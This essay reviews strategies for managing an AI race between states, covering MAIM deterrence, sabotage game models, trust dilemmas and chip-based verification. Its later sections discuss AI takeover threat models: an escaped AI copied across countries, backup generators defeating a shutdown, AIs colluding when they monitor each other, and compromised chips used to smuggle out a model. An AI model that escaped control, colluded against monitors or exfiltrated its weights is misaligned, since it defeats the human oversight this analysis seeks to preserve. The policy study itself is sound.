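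Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Escalating sabotage forces the state to spend money on protection, steers it away from the riskiest methods and reveals its intentions, which justifies stronger measures later. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that nobody will reach dominance with the weaker claim that rivals will slow each other down. They add that in practice a state expecting such a response wouldn't keep racing regardless of the consequences. That depends on the response doing a lot of harm, and a more harmful response makes a wider war more likely.

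### Whether a state can afford to wait

Under MAD, a country can safely wait rather than strike first, because its submarines would survive a nuclear attack and could destroy the attacker. A country that waits too long under MAIM, however, may find that its rival has superintelligence and that its own submarines no longer protect it.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM can't work as MAD has, because it lacks reliable retaliation and victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation or on identifying the attacker. They describe it as a threat to act beforehand, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that the risk of sabotage deters a project even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

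Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the lack of retaliation doesn't make the threat empty. But MAD is stable because neither side gains by going first, and MAIM loses that source of stability because it relies on going first. Iran also lacked nuclear weapons of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They blame this risk on the race to superintelligence and think MAIM would make such a war less likely.

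How long a state could safely wait depends on how fast a recursion would go. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, too short for rivals to notice, decide and act. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that inspection could let states agree on earlier red lines, leaving a wider margin. If Abecassis is right, those lines would have to forbid much of what AI companies now do.

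Waiting while a rival pulls ahead in AI might not be fatal. James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why states fail to settle their disputes, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If so, a state that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, and it has much less reason to bomb its rival. The existing nuclear threat would then maintain the balance.

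### A game in which both sides sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In later versions, breakthrough "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. Root then adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

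The table uses invented payoffs to illustrate how such changes can work. Each number is one country's payoff, and the other country faces the same game.

| Version of the game | Neither sabotages | Only this country sabotages | Only the other sabotages | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| With breakthrough weapons | 4 | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| With a shared risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

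When only growth matters, a country gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4 by sabotaging a rival that doesn't sabotage it, and 1 instead of 0 by sabotaging a rival that does. Both countries therefore sabotage and get 1 each, though they would have got 4 each if neither had.

In the second row, every undamaged AI programme has a 20% chance of producing a weapon that is worth 10 points to its owner and lowers the other country's payoff by 10. These chances cancel out if neither country sabotages the other, but a country that sabotages alone keeps its own chance and removes its rival's. Sabotage now gains a country 3 points instead of 1, whatever the other does.

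Repetition normally helps in games like this, because a country that cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. If a rival answers any sabotage by sabotaging forever, holding back is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 25% with the payoffs in the first row, or at least 50% with those in the second. These thresholds become harder to meet as a decisive breakthrough gets closer, because the breakthrough may end the game. Root's finding that repetition makes matters worse also makes sense if damage carries over, so that a country that held back in one round starts the next one weaker.

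For the third row, suppose that sabotage by either country leads to a hurried, secretive race with a 5% chance of a disaster that would take 40 points from each. The expected loss is 2 points each, whether one country sabotages or both. Each country now prefers to do whatever its rival does. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

MAIM and Root's basic game both involve mutual sabotage. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make carrying it out unnecessary, whereas in Root's game the sabotage happens and harms both economies.

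### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach the third kind of game by a different argument. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in ability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are rational, well informed and determined to survive. Without the first assumption, there is little reason to race, because rivals could catch up before a gradual advantage became decisive.

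Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions must also accept three dangers. One is that rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may attack it with conventional weapons, cyberattacks or even limited nuclear strikes. They would hold back only if they didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves. The first exception contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The second is unlikely because a project of that size would be hard to hide. As for the third, if rivals think they can win the race, the United States might lose it.

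The second danger is losing control of the system. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat those of the state that built it, and control is hardest during the kind of sudden leap that would make the system decisive. The third danger is that the system stays under control and gives the few people who command it enough power to end democracy at home. A government with a 70% chance of avoiding each danger would have only a 34% chance of avoiding all three.

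They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws the same distinction. It treats a race that could destroy everyone as a game with two equilibria, one in which all hold back and one in which all race.

States may race even when they know that racing is self-defeating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which racing has a negative expected value but letting the rival win is worse. If leading is worth −10 and following −30, a state that expects its rival to race will race too. The model predicts that voluntary pauses won't help because they leave these payoffs unchanged. Katzke and Futerman could accept this prediction, since they want restraint that each side can check.

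### What assurance would have to verify

Negotiators have failed before to agree on how to check that a state isn't doing something. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the nuclear test ban talks. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest for other countries to tell from earthquakes.

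Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about AI because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the leading AI companies train their strongest models in commercial data centres and sell access to those models. An inspector would therefore have to both find a computation and judge its purpose.

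Inspecting AI chips might solve part of this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that can prove what the chip has done and limit what it will do. Among other uses, such chips could guarantee a balance of power by limiting how far AI can shift power from one state to another. States that fear each other could then agree on limits without trusting each other's word, which would remove the commitment problem that sudden shifts in power create.

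Each side would have to believe that the design has no hidden back door, so the two sides might design it together or put two processors, one from each bloc, in every chip. Inspectors would have to watch the factories, track the chips to registered data centres and account for older chips that lack the device. Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and stockpiles.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one. The Indiana site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, so a cheat who wanted a cluster 1% of that size for secret training would need about 4,700 compromised devices and would face a 99% chance of detection at this stage. The method is much less effective against theft, because smuggling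 a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised device, which the sample would catch one time in a thousand.

*AI 2040*, a plan from 2026, relies on mutual transparency between the United States and China. To be reassured, each government would have to see what the other's known data centres are doing and be confident that there are no large unknown ones. It would also have to know whether people or AIs are directing the research, which satellites cannot show.

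A government has to understand its own AI industry before it can open it to a rival. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models states that first decide how closely to oversee their own companies and then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state without registers of computing power, licences and audits can't prove that it is complying, even if it is. Fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if others can detect it. As AGI seems closer, less time remains to punish cheating. The paper therefore suggests agreements that tie a state's position after AGI to its earlier behaviour.

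Some analysts would rely less on controlling the rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doesn't find the threat of sabotage credible and favours restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to protect its AI systems and prepare counters to an enemy's AI-assisted weapons, whoever leads. Little of this requires a rival's cooperation, so there is less to verify, but it assumes that defences can cope with whatever the rival builds, an assumption that advocates of MAIM reject. Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, finds unresolved assumptions behind all seven broad strategies he compares, including deterrence, and recommends keeping options open.

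Threats and assurance may also depend on each other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that suspicious states won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one. The same threat could then enforce the agreements. They think deterrence only has to last some years, until states can build something they can verify.

### After AIs begin to act for themselves

In all these schemes, people decide whether to race, inspect or strike. The targets are data centres that belong to a state, and the threat works because that state's leaders don't want to lose them. An AI that has escaped its owner may have copies in several countries and no government behind it that others could threaten.

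Governments would struggle to switch off even an AI running in their own country. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American authorities couldn't quickly and legally cut the electricity to a system that had escaped control. The authorities might not know where it was running, and in two recent cases backup generators kept data centres going after the grid connection failed. Cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, because a more capable one would probably have moved elsewhere.

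States will also hand parts of the deterrence system to AIs. If a recursion could take weeks, a government will want AIs to watch rival laboratories, judge whether they have crossed a line and prepare the response. American and Chinese AIs would then be checking each other's work, an arrangement Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to exploit by colluding. Less capable AIs could start a conflict by mistake, too quickly for people to correct the error.

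Hardware limits have a better chance of surviving this change, because a chip built to block a forbidden computation blocks it whether a person or an AI gives the order. But the limits would have to withstand attacks by AIs far better at finding flaws than the engineers who designed the chips. The fear of losing control could also unite governments that otherwise distrust each other. A recursion in one country would threaten its allies as well as its enemies, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the allies to be alarmed too.

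Deterrence could also succeed completely and still leave people at risk from AI. It is meant to stop any one project from leaping ahead, so it gives states no reason to object when many companies in several countries run more human-level AIs every year. Karnofsky fears that these AIs could unite against humanity.
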